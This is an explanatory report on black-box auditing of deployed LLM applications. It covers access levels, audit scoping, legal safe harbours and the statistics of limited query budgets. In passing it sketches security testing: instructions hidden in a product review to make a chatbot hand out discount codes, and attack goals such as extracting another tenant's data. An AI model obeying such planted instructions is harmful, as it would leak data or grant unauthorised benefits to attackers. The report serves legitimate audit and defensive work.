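# Black-box auditing of deployed large language model applications

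## What an outside auditor can see of an LLM application

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, one word or part of a word at a time. Most people use one through an application, such as a shop's support chatbot or a tool that summarises medical notes. The organisation that offers the application, the deployer, often rents the model from another company, the provider, and adds its own instructions, documents, filters and tools. In black-box auditing, an auditor tests such an application from outside by sending it requests and judging the replies against stated criteria.

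*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives several reasons for black-box auditing. The company does not have to expose its trade secrets, the same tests still run after its engineers rebuild the system's internals, the work costs less than deeper inspection, and the auditor can test situations that have not come up yet. However, the auditor knows no more than any user does about the application's many internal components.

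### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks a shoe retailer's chatbot, "I wore these once. Can I still send them back?" An input filter first checks the message and may block it or remove sensitive details such as a card number. The model then receives the remaining text along with the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions on tone and limits and is normally hidden from users. Many applications also use retrieval, in which a search component finds relevant passages in a document store, here the returns policy, and adds them to the model's input. The model may also call a tool, which is another program that can, for example, look up the order's delivery date. After the model drafts an answer, an output filter checks the draft for harmful or private material, and the customer sees only what the filter allows.

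Apart from the tool call, this is the typical layout in the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Some applications are more complex because they keep a memory of earlier conversations, call the model several times for one question, or run certain components only when an earlier one flags something.

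The auditor sees only the text that went in and the reply that came out. Suppose the chatbot says worn shoes can be returned within 90 days, when the shop accepts only unworn shoes, within 30 days. The document store may hold last year's policy, the search may have fetched the page on faulty goods, or the model may have received the right passage and written something else, perhaps because the system prompt tells it to keep customers happy. The auditor would see the same reply in each case. A refusal is no easier to trace, since either filter, the system prompt or the model's training could produce it.

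The deployer can separate these causes by running one component alone, or by switching it off and seeing how the whole application changes, as IMDA describes. An outside auditor can do neither. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists this inability to isolate components among the main limits of black-box auditing, with input and output filters as its example. Correct replies can also mislead an auditor. As IMDA points out, an application may retrieve irrelevant documents and still answer correctly, and an auditor who grades only the answer will pass it.

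An LLM application can fail even when each component does roughly its job. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh give the hypothetical example of a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, a database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside classification service labels the combination a crisis. The result is a formal report about a passing complaint. Neumann and Singh argue that an audit of the whole application might show that something happened without showing why or how.

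Tracing a drop in quality to its cause can be hard even with full access to the application. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three unrelated changes in the product around the model. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. On March 26, it shipped a change with a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for an hour. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter replies, which hurt the quality of the code. Because each change affected different users at different times, together they looked like a broad, patchy decline. The company's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and its engineers needed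 more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the deletion bug alone. An auditor who saw only the replies could have measured the decline but would have had almost no chance of separating its three causes.

### Why a good model score does not settle the matter

None of those three changes affected Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to the model, so anyone testing the model there during those weeks would not have detected them. This is the basic problem with judging an application's quality by its model's published scores.

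In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared seven chat systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families with the closest matching models on the providers' APIs, using identical questions from nine standard test sets. They ran every question five times, each time in a fresh chat, and sent the paired requests within seconds of each other so that an update would not fall between them. They turned off memory, personalisation and tools such as web search, except that in Gemini they could only instruct the model not to search.

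On average, the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher in accuracy than the chat product. It also scored 2.1 points higher on a measure of how often two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between two successive models, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. The team then tried to make the API behave like the chat product by adding publicly circulated system prompts and varying the sampling and reasoning settings. Some of these changes shifted the results, but none reliably closed the gap.

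Providers do not disclose which version of a model serves each chat, so Wang and colleagues could match the chat and API models only approximately, and part of the gap may come from differences between the models. This hardly matters to an auditor, because the user gets the chat product whatever the reason for the gap. The gap also varied a lot between systems and test sets, so an auditor cannot estimate an application's score by subtracting 3.4 from the API score.

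These were also general-purpose chat products with most of their extras turned off. A retailer's chatbot has its own document store, filters and instructions, any of which can make it better or worse than the bare model. No public test set covers that retailer's returns policy. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), based on a Singaporean programme that tested real applications, draws the same conclusion and calls for shifting attention from the safety of models to the reliability of whole applications.

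### Levels of access

Testers describe an auditor's access with "box" terms borrowed from software testing. As Casper and colleagues define them, black-box access lets the auditor design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings. White-box access is full access to the model, so the auditor can inspect its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and internal activity, and can retrain it. Casper and colleagues add their own term, outside-the-box access, for access to documents, source code, training data, deployment details and internal test results.

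Some model APIs return output probabilities along with the text. These are the probabilities the model computes for each possible next word before picking one. A "yes" that the model gave a 51% chance and a "yes" it gave 99% look identical on the screen, but the first will often turn into a "no" when the auditor asks again. Attackers can use the probabilities to guide their search for a harmful prompt. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators can use them to get less noisy measurements, but that they can also reveal details of a model's size and design, which is one reason for a company to withhold them.

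Casper and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues, and Cen and Alur all class these probabilities as grey-box. The testing firm Verify AI instead includes them in "black box" in its account of auditing an insurer's road-safety chatbot, published in AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot*. The firm saw only the final text, and it calls that position "no-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigating incidents after the fact, uses "grey-box" to mean having the deployer's logs, system prompts and document stores but not the model's weights.

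| What the auditor has | Casper and colleagues | Verify AI | *AI Forensics* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final replies only | Black-box | No-box | Black-box |
| Replies and output probabilities | Grey-box | Black-box | Not placed |
| System prompt and other deployment details | Outside-the-box | White-box | Grey-box |
| Model weights | White-box | White-box | White-box |

Definitions of access levels can vary even within a single document. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, under grey-box access in its glossary, but its catalogue of access types lists probabilities and logits together with plain querying through an API.

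This report follows Casper and colleagues' usage, which is more practical for applications. Black-box access means that the auditor chooses the inputs and sees only the final outputs, while access to output probabilities counts as grey-box. A chatbot on a web page normally returns only text, whatever else the underlying model could supply, so outside auditors most often have the first kind of access, and it should have the more common name. Anyone reading another firm's "black-box" audit should still check whether the auditors could see output probabilities.

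Outside-the-box access, such as reading the system prompt or interviewing staff, is best treated separately from access to the model. An auditor confined to the chat window may still have it, and will design better tests as a result. Charnock and colleagues similarly distinguish access to the model, information about it and time. Time is easy to forget but can be short. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access alone cannot support a rigorous audit, while Cen and Alur defend it as the minimum that every auditor should get.

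### What makes a test an audit

Cen and Alur define an audit as a systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria fixed in advance. They distinguish internal auditors, who belong to the organisation, from external auditors, whom the organisation hires, and from third parties such as regulators or journalists, whom it does not hire. External auditors and third parties are both outside auditors, and much of an audit's value to its readers comes from the auditor's independence from the deployer.

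Some authors would not call black-box work on its own an audit. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for examinations based on deep access to non-public information, and use "assessment" for the wider class. However, they are writing about companies that build the most advanced models, and explicitly set aside companies that only deploy them. For a deployed application, using "audit" more loosely is harmless as long as the auditor states what access they had.

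An audit may use a benchmark, which consists of a fixed set of questions, a measure such as the percentage correct, and a grader. A score of 92% becomes an audit finding only once somebody has specified what score the application needs. IMDA observes that no universal threshold exists, because a medical diagnosis tool needs a different level of accuracy from a general enquiry desk.

In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the application fail, changing their approach as they learn from its replies. (IMDA also uses the term for tests with harmless simulated users.) Red teaming finds failures that a fixed list of questions would miss. But because the testers are trying to cause failures, finding forty harmful replies in a week doesn't show how often ordinary customers get one. In a pilot evaluation, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, ran model testing, red teaming and field testing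 as separate exercises.

A review of management processes examines the organisation through minutes, approval records, staff interviews and written procedures. It may assess these against a checklist such as Singapore's AI Verify framework or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. A company can keep exemplary records and still run a chatbot that gives customers an invented returns policy. A poorly managed company can also run a chatbot that replies well, so good replies are not evidence of good management. Cen and Alur concede that black-box audits cannot establish whether developers follow best practice or what they intended.

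### Six qualities to test

Performance is how often the application replies acceptably to the requests people ordinarily send it. The invented 90-day returns window is a performance failure, and so is refusing to answer a reasonable question about returns.

An application is robust if its replies stay acceptable when a request is repeated or changed in ways that should not matter. A chatbot is not robust if it answers no to "Can I return worn shoes?" but yes when the same question contains a spelling mistake, or if it answers the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday.

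A fair chatbot gives equivalent treatment to two customers who differ only in a characteristic that ought to be irrelevant, such as ethnicity or sex. It fails if it systematically offers one a refund and the other store credit when their complaints are the same and only their names differ.

Explainability is whether the application can give faithful reasons for its output, meaning reasons that name the factors that determined it. Suppose the chatbot refuses a refund "because the purchase is too old", but also refuses one for a recent purchase and grants the refund when the customer's postcode changes. Its explanation is fluent but false, since the decision depended on the postcode. Casper and colleagues report that language models' explanations of their own decisions tend to be unfaithful in this way.

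Privacy concerns whether the application keeps personal or confidential information from people with no right to it. For example, the application fails if a customer asks about a delivery and receives a stranger's home address.

Security is the application's ability to resist someone trying to make it break its rules. The attacker may type hostile instructions directly or plant them in material that the application will later read. For example, an attacker might hide a line in a product review that gets the chatbot to hand out discount codes.

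These categories can overlap. If a hidden instruction makes the application reveal a stranger's address, the failure concerns both privacy and security, and the auditor has to decide beforehand where to count it. Other lists also divide the risks differently. IMDA uses five: fabricated or inaccurate answers, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. It does not list explainability, and it treats robustness as something to check while testing for those five risks.

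## Setting the scope, the access terms and the order of phases

An auditor can't answer "Is the chatbot fair?" until somebody decides which requests count, what makes a reply unacceptable and how many unacceptable replies are too many. A fictional example shows how an auditor might make these decisions. A city offers tenants an advice chatbot on its website. The chatbot answers questions about rent, deposits, repairs and eviction, using a document store of housing law and city guidance. If a tenant logs in and asks about a repair complaint, the chatbot looks it up in the city's records. The chatbot also decides whether to offer the tenant an appointment with a legal adviser, and gives a reason. The city rents the model from a provider and has hired an outside auditor, who sees only the final replies. The auditor has a query budget of 20,000 requests, and each turn of a conversation counts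 as one.

### From a worry to a testable claim

The auditor first has to choose which risks to test. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring What Matters* how GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, made this choice for its own chatbots. They argue that general lists of AI risks are only a starting point, because the same fault matters more in one application than in another. A maker of aerospace parts can't accept wrong technical answers but may not worry about hateful content, whereas hateful content is unacceptable in a companion chatbot and an occasional made-up answer is tolerable. GovTech settled on three categories: undesirable content, specialist advice from an unqualified source, and political content. It then split specialist advice by field, so that testers could skip fields that didn't apply. For example, a chatbot that teaches biology doesn't have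 to refuse medical questions.

IMDA recommends starting from what people use the application for, then checking which risks arise in each use and how serious the consequences would be. In the fictional city, a tenant who misses the deadline for contesting an eviction may lose their home, so wrong advice ranks first among the risks.

A claim such as "the chatbot gives tenants bad advice" is too vague to test until the auditor specifies a population of requests, a metric, a threshold and a stopping rule.

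The population is the set of requests that the claim covers. For the fictional chatbot, it could be the questions tenants ordinarily ask about rent, deposits, repairs and eviction, in their usual proportions. The city's chat logs would show those proportions. Without the logs, the auditor could use records from the city's telephone advice line, though people may phone about different problems than they type about. IMDA advises including both common questions and questions where accuracy is critical, such as those about legally binding actions. An auditor who adds eviction questions for this reason should report them separately or reweight the results, because otherwise the overall failure rate no longer describes ordinary use.

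The metric is what the auditor counts. IMDA separates precision, the share of statements in a reply that are correct, from completeness, the share of the expected answer that the reply contains. If the fictional chatbot correctly tells a tenant that they can contest an eviction notice but leaves out the deadline, its precision is perfect but its completeness is poor. IMDA suggests that precision may come first in a question-answering application, because users can ask follow-up questions. This would be a mistake in the fictional city, since a tenant who doesn't know about the deadline won't ask about it. A better metric is the share of replies that a housing lawyer marks as wrong or as missing something the tenant needs.

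The threshold is the pass mark. For severe or irreversible harms, IMDA recommends a "hard gate", where even rare failures are unacceptable. For example, the fictional city might require that the chatbot never tell a tenant who has been illegally locked out by their landlord that they have to leave. Where there is no obvious absolute limit, IMDA recommends comparing the application with human staff, similar applications, the underlying model or the application's previous version. If the city's checks found that its telephone advisers gave faulty advice in 5% of calls, 5% is a defensible limit for the chatbot too.

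Thresholds don't transfer easily from one test to another. Litmus, GovTech's testing service for government applications, has a default pass mark of 95% safe replies, but its 1,600 prompts are designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing answers. A chatbot that fails on 5% of such prompts may do much better or worse on ordinary questions about deposits.

IMDA wants testers to set the threshold before testing, so that nobody moves it after seeing the results. It allows later changes if the tester documents the evidence for them. For instance, an application with a 99% score may need a stricter limit if the remaining 1% of replies are dangerous. Goh and colleagues are less strict, and suggest using the first results as a baseline for deciding what is safe enough. That is reasonable for a team improving its own product, but an outside auditor who did it would be choosing a threshold to suit the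 application under audit. An auditor with no idea what to expect can use a small pilot to set the threshold, and leave the pilot's replies out of the final count.

The stopping rule sets when the auditor stops sending requests. An auditor who checks the results every evening and stops when they look good will pass too many applications. For the fictional chatbot's performance, the simplest rule is to grade all 3,000 replies planned for that phase, regardless of the early results. A hard gate needs a different rule because one confirmed failure is enough to fail the application. For attacks, the auditor might choose ten goals, such as getting the chatbot to reveal another tenant's complaint, and allow 300 attempts at each, moving to the next goal after the first success. If the search finds nothing, readers can use the number of attempts to judge how thorough it was.

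Written out in full, the performance claim is specific enough that the chatbot's replies could disprove it: "When tenants ask the chatbot their ordinary questions about rent, deposits, repairs and eviction, no more than 5% of its replies are wrong or leave out something the tenant needs, as judged by a housing lawyer on a sample of 3,000."

### What the published designs cover

IMDA's Starter Kit divides the work into three steps: identifying the relevant risks and setting thresholds, testing for those risks, and assessing the results. In the testing step, IMDA puts the outputs of the whole application before its components. IMDA drew on the experience of more than 30 companies that had tried out such testing in a Singaporean pilot.

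IMDA wrote the Starter Kit mainly for testing before launch, when the development team can still inspect and repair the application. An outside auditor can use its thresholds, output tests and method for choosing risks, but can't run the component tests. The suggested test sets are small, with at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to show that a chatbot often gets deposits wrong, but not to reliably distinguish a 4% failure rate from a 6% one. Explainability is not among the Starter Kit's five risks.

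NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a more open-ended draft framework, on which the agency took comments until October 6. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation following the draft builds its own assessment from tests called Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

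*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the four stages of the work as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". In the fictional example, the city would first state what it needs to know about its chatbot, then design suitable tests, run them, and ask what the results support. Because the draft contains no standard list of tests, it neither excludes nor requires any of the six qualities, and a city could complete all four stages without testing security.

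Marks, who has spent much of his career on technology risk assessments, approves of this freedom because organisations can become very good at completing an assessment without assessing the right risk. The draft warns of Goodhart's law, that a measure can stop being a good one once people target it. A deployer who knows the auditor's questions can tune a chatbot to answer them and leave everything else unchanged. Marks would want to know what the evaluators didn't test. An auditor using such a flexible framework should state this for each of the six qualities, or readers may assume that whatever goes unmentioned passed.

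Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, proposed three layers of audits: governance audits of the companies that build models, audits of the models before release, and audits of the applications built on them. The results from each layer inform the others. For example, if a model audit had found weak legal reasoning in Spanish, the fictional city's auditor would know to include Spanish questions. But a black-box auditor of one deployed application works only in the last layer and often receives no results from the other two.

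Mökander and colleagues start from a list of six risks: discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from users trusting human-like systems too much, and environmental and automation harms. The list has no separate entry for robustness or explainability. They also deliberately leave open who should carry out an audit and how to ensure that someone acts on it. An auditor has to settle at least part of this with the deployer before sending the first request.

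### What to agree before the first request

The rate limit, the number of requests the auditor may send per minute or per day, determines how long the audit lasts. At 1,000 requests a day, the fictional audit takes at least 20 days. The limit should cover requests sent to the whole application through one interface, with all filters on. Goh and colleagues recommend that development teams provide a single API so that testers can automate their requests and still treat the application as a black box. NIST also tested applications through an API in its pilot evaluation.

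The auditor also needs test accounts, and a promise that the deployer won't close them for sending hostile requests. But this arrangement lets the deployer recognise the auditor's accounts, and it can then treat them better than everyone else's, so it is worth asking for permission to send some requests from ordinary accounts that the deployer can't identify.

Another decision is whether to test the production system, which serves real users, or a staging system, a separate copy for tests. In production, every appointment the fictional chatbot gives an invented tenant is unavailable to real tenants. A staging copy avoids this, but it may have older documents or looser filters, so its results may not hold for the public version. A sensible compromise is to run potentially disruptive tests in staging and repeat a small share of them in production.

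The deployer may well want to change the application during the 20 days of testing, so the agreement should either freeze it or require the deployer to report each change with its date and time. IMDA recommends repeating the original tests after significant changes, including new features and changes to the model, system prompt, architecture or connections to other systems. The provider may change the model without the deployer knowing, so if the provider offers fixed model versions, the city should use one for the length of the audit.

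The auditor's requests should contain only invented people, but the replies may still expose real ones. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) sets out rules for researchers that also suit a private agreement. Under these rules, a tester who comes across somebody else's data must stop, report it immediately and delete all copies. The parties should also agree who keeps the transcripts, for how long, and whether the provider may train on them. A model trained on the test questions may do well on them in the next audit without having improved otherwise.

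Finally, the auditor should secure the right to publish before either side knows the results. Under Longpre and colleagues' rules, a flaw stays confidential for an agreed period after it is reported, usually 90 days, so that the deployer has time to fix it. The deployer can reasonably ask the auditor to correct factual errors and leave out working attack instructions. If the deployer can also block publication of the findings, readers should assume that only favorable audits are published.

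### Provider terms, safe harbours and legal powers

The deployer's permission may not be enough, because the deployer is a customer of the provider. As of mid-2025, OpenAI's services agreement for businesses prohibited reverse engineering, getting around rate limits and bypassing safety measures. It also barred customers from transferring API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's requests, to third parties. If the fictional city used OpenAI's models under those terms, it couldn't just give the auditor its key. The auditor's attacks would also reach OpenAI under the city's name, and if OpenAI suspended the city's account, the chatbot could go offline for every tenant.

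The mid-2026 version of Anthropic's usage policy exempts security research from its section on hacking and malware if the system's owner has authorised the work or the work is part of an official programme for reporting flaws. The exemption covers only that section, so an auditor who plans to get the model to write other prohibited material should ask the provider for written permission.

An auditor without an agreement, such as a journalist, has less protection. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney. One artist investigating whether Midjourney reproduced copyrighted images repeatedly lost his account without warning. The lost subscriptions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Longpre and colleagues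 note that their evidence comes from people who went ahead with such research, so it leaves out anyone the terms deterred. In the United States, companies might also try to sue researchers under laws against unauthorised computer access and against circumventing copyright protection.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to penalise their accounts and offers an appeal if it does so by mistake. Researchers need both, since a company that never sues can still end a study by closing an account. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of the seven developers compared offered comprehensive protection at the time. Meta and Anthropic, for example, kept the sole right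 to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI did extend its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal.

On January 20, HackerOne (2026), which connects companies with outside security researchers, launched a standard legal safe harbour for AI research. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, it covers attempts to bypass safety measures as well as tests of unintended outputs and robustness. An organisation that adopts it can't withdraw the protection retroactively, and shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith. Each organisation has to opt in to the AI version, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for conventional security research applies to new programmes by default. Opting in doesn't add any system to the list that researchers may test. The promise also covers only the adopting organisation's own legal action, so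 if the fictional city adopted it, the model's provider could still object.

No company can promise immunity from prosecution. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, and HackerOne later pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI, as CyberScoop reported. Testing whether an image generator will produce illegal material can itself be a crime in some places, whatever the tester's motive.

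Regulators can sometimes compel access, but the most prominent new powers concern models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can serve many applications. Article 92 allows it to evaluate such a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the provider's documents don't settle the question. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and it can fine a provider that refuses. If the fictional city were in the EU, the Commission could use these powers on the company that supplies the city's model. The powers don't extend to every application built on that model, and they don't give a private auditor the right to test the city's chatbot.

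### Dividing 20,000 queries

The fictional audit has seven phases. The first checks the application's identity, meaning whether the auditor is testing the same system that tenants use and whether that system stays the same. Each of the other six phases tests one quality.

| Phase | Queries | What it needs from earlier phases |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1,000 | Nothing |
| Performance | 3,000 | A known, stable application |
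| Robustness | 4,000 | Questions with graded replies |
| Fairness | 5,000 | The normal variation between repeated replies |
| Explainability | 2,000 | Details that are known to change decisions |
| Privacy | 2,000 | A record of normal replies and refusals |
| Security | 3,000 | The same record, and leads from all phases |

Fairness gets the most queries because it involves comparing replies to requests that differ only in the person described. Each comparison takes at least two requests, so 5,000 queries allow at most 2,500 comparisons, which the auditor has to spread over several characteristics. The 3,000 queries for security are modest compared with GovTech's tests of two chatbots, which used 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 more complex ones that the team made by applying attack templates to the basic set. Sending each complex prompt once would exceed the fictional auditor's whole query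 budget, so the auditor has to select attacks and adapt them to the replies.

The order of the phases depends mainly on what each one needs from the earlier ones. Suppose the fictional chatbot offers an appointment to a tenant called Emily but not to one called Fatima. This is weak evidence of unfairness if the chatbot also gives Emily different answers on different days. Robustness therefore comes before fairness, because the auditor must know how much replies to identical requests vary before interpreting a difference between names. Both phases use questions with graded replies from the performance phase. Explainability comes after fairness because an auditor who knows that a tenant's postcode changes the decision can check whether the chatbot's stated reasons ever mention it.

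Privacy and security testing also comes late for practical reasons. Hostile requests can get accounts blocked, and if they came first, an auditor who lost access on the second day would have no performance results. The deployer's staff may also notice the attacks and tighten a filter, so that any fairness results collected afterwards would describe a different chatbot from the one in the performance phase. Ordinary testing does little to hinder later attacks, and often helps them by revealing how the chatbot refuses, which documents it quotes and what it can look up.

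This order is a reasoned choice, not a standard. One drawback is that a serious security hole may stay open for weeks before the auditor looks for it. IMDA advises putting effort into the risks that matter most, which is a good argument for testing security first if the application can move money or delete records. A separate staging copy with its own accounts largely removes the conflict, since the auditor can attack it while the other phases run elsewhere. Without one, the auditor can at least report any hard-gate failure on the day they find it instead of at the end of the phase.

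Leaving security until last also makes it the easiest phase to cut when earlier ones overrun. The fictional auditor therefore sets aside the 3,000 security queries at the start and doesn't use them in other phases. The auditor also holds back some identity queries, because an application that was stable in the first week may change in the third. Of the 1,000 identity queries, the auditor sends 400 at the beginning and 100 before each of the remaining six phases.

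## What a limited number of queries can prove

An auditor can prove that an application fails a hard gate by finding one bad reply, but no finite number of good replies can prove that it passes. If the fictional chatbot once tells a tenant who has been illegally locked out that they have to leave, then it can make that mistake, even if it answers the next thousand tenants correctly. A thousand good replies don't rule out a bad one to a different wording of the question, or to the same wording on another day. Good replies do limit how often failures can plausibly occur, and that limit depends on how many queries the auditor sent and how they chose them.

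### From a count to an interval

Suppose the housing lawyer grades the 3,000 replies in the fictional performance phase and marks 120 of them as faulty, a failure rate of 4%. Another 3,000 questions from the same population would give a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval allows for this luck of the draw. If the auditor repeated the whole exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a measured rate $\hat{p}$ from $n$ independent replies, the usual formula is

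$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured rate tends to be from the true rate. Here it is 0.36 percentage points, so the interval runs from 3.3% to 4.7%, and the chatbot meets the city's 5% limit. With 138 faulty replies, the interval would run from 3.9% to 5.3%, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the chatbot met the limit. More queries would narrow the interval, but halving its width takes four times as many.

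The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 small tests of systems whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a sample contains no failures, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the application never fails.

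Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that most statistical software can calculate. For 4 failures in 100 replies, the usual formula gives 0.2% to 7.8%, while Wilson's gives 1.6% to 9.8%. The choice of formula matters for a test set of the size IMDA suggests, but for the fictional 3,000 replies it moves each end of the interval by less than a tenth of a percentage point. None of these intervals accounts for grading mistakes, which the auditor has to correct for separately.

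### The rule of three

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent queries all get good replies is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

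Suppose none of the 3,000 replies contains advice that could lead to a tenant losing their home. The upper bound on the rate of such advice is then 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the fictional chatbot has 50,000 conversations a day and answers one question in each, this result is still compatible with up to 50 dangerous replies a day. The true number may be zero, but the auditor cannot tell from this sample.

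| Queries without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows | Chance of missing a one-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 74% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 7.5 | 14% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 | 5% |

A one-in-10,000 failure would affect five tenants a day, but the fictional auditor would have a 14% chance of missing it even after using the whole budget to look for it.

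Serious failures in real products can be rarer still. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. In every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, their automated grader found about 63 with prohibited harassment and 4 with prohibited self-harm content. At those rates, a random sample of 3,000 replies would have a 15% chance of containing no such harassment and an 89% chance of containing no such self-harm content.

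The bound also applies only to the whole population of questions. If one tenant question in 200 concerns an illegal lockout, a sample of 3,000 includes about 15 of them, and 15 good replies leave an upper bound of 18% on the failure rate for lockout questions. To lower that bound to 1%, an auditor needs about 300 lockout questions, all with good replies.

### What the bound takes for granted

Tenants misspell words, leave out important facts and ask about two problems at once. If an auditor writes 3,000 tidy questions instead, the bound holds only for tidy questions. It also fails if the deployer treats the auditor's account better than a tenant's.

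Williams and colleagues measured how much the source of the questions matters. They took past conversations, had a newer model write the next reply, and compared how often it misbehaved with how often it did so after release. Predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for predictions from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. An outside auditor can therefore use public conversations to get a rough estimate for a general chatbot, but no such collection exists for the fictional city's tenants.

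Difficult prompts are worse than ordinary conversations at predicting whether a model will produce prohibited content more or less often once deployed. For types of prohibited content whose real rate had changed by at least half, OpenAI's set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, compared with 92% for ordinary conversations.

Even a well-chosen list of questions is only a sample. NIST's publication AI 800-3, which the agency's *New Report* introduced in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed list, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Uncertainty intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the variation from selecting the questions. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant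 on the list but not in the population. A claim about tenants' ordinary questions concerns the population, so the auditor needs the wider interval.

NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system. In its analysis of 22 language models on three benchmarks, the mixed models often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but they require more assumptions about the data.

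Replies to the same question also vary, because models choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing test results, points out that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. An application with a 10% chance of replying badly to a question will pass a single test of that question nine times out of ten, so one good reply doesn't show that it handles the question safely.

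*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates variation between questions from variation between replies to the same question. Asking each question several times reduces only the second kind. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

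But those repeats are extra queries, and an auditor with a fixed budget gets a more precise estimate by asking new questions instead. In the same example, asking 1,000 questions three times each gives a standard error 29% larger than asking 3,000 questions once each. The fictional auditor should therefore ask each performance question once and leave repetition to the robustness phase.

The most tempting mistake is to write 300 questions, reword each one ten times and report 3,000 queries. If the chatbot misunderstands a rule about deposits, it will probably get most of the ten wordings wrong, so they provide much less information than ten unrelated questions. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which for a failure rate in a large sample comes to

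$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \left(f_c - m_c\,\hat{p}\right)^2}$$

Here $m_c$ is the number of replies in group $c$, $f_c$ is how many of them are faulty, and $\hat{p}$ is the overall failure rate. The bracket is the group's count of faulty replies minus the count expected at the overall rate. If replies in a group tend to be good or bad together, these differences are large and the error grows. In Miller's tests of Anthropic models, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

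*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that an auditor who ignores such groups can badly overstate how precisely a score is known. Qiu gave a small mathematics model 100 problems at a time, either from 100 different templates or as ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide, but they contained the model's true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and only 51% of the time with ten templates.

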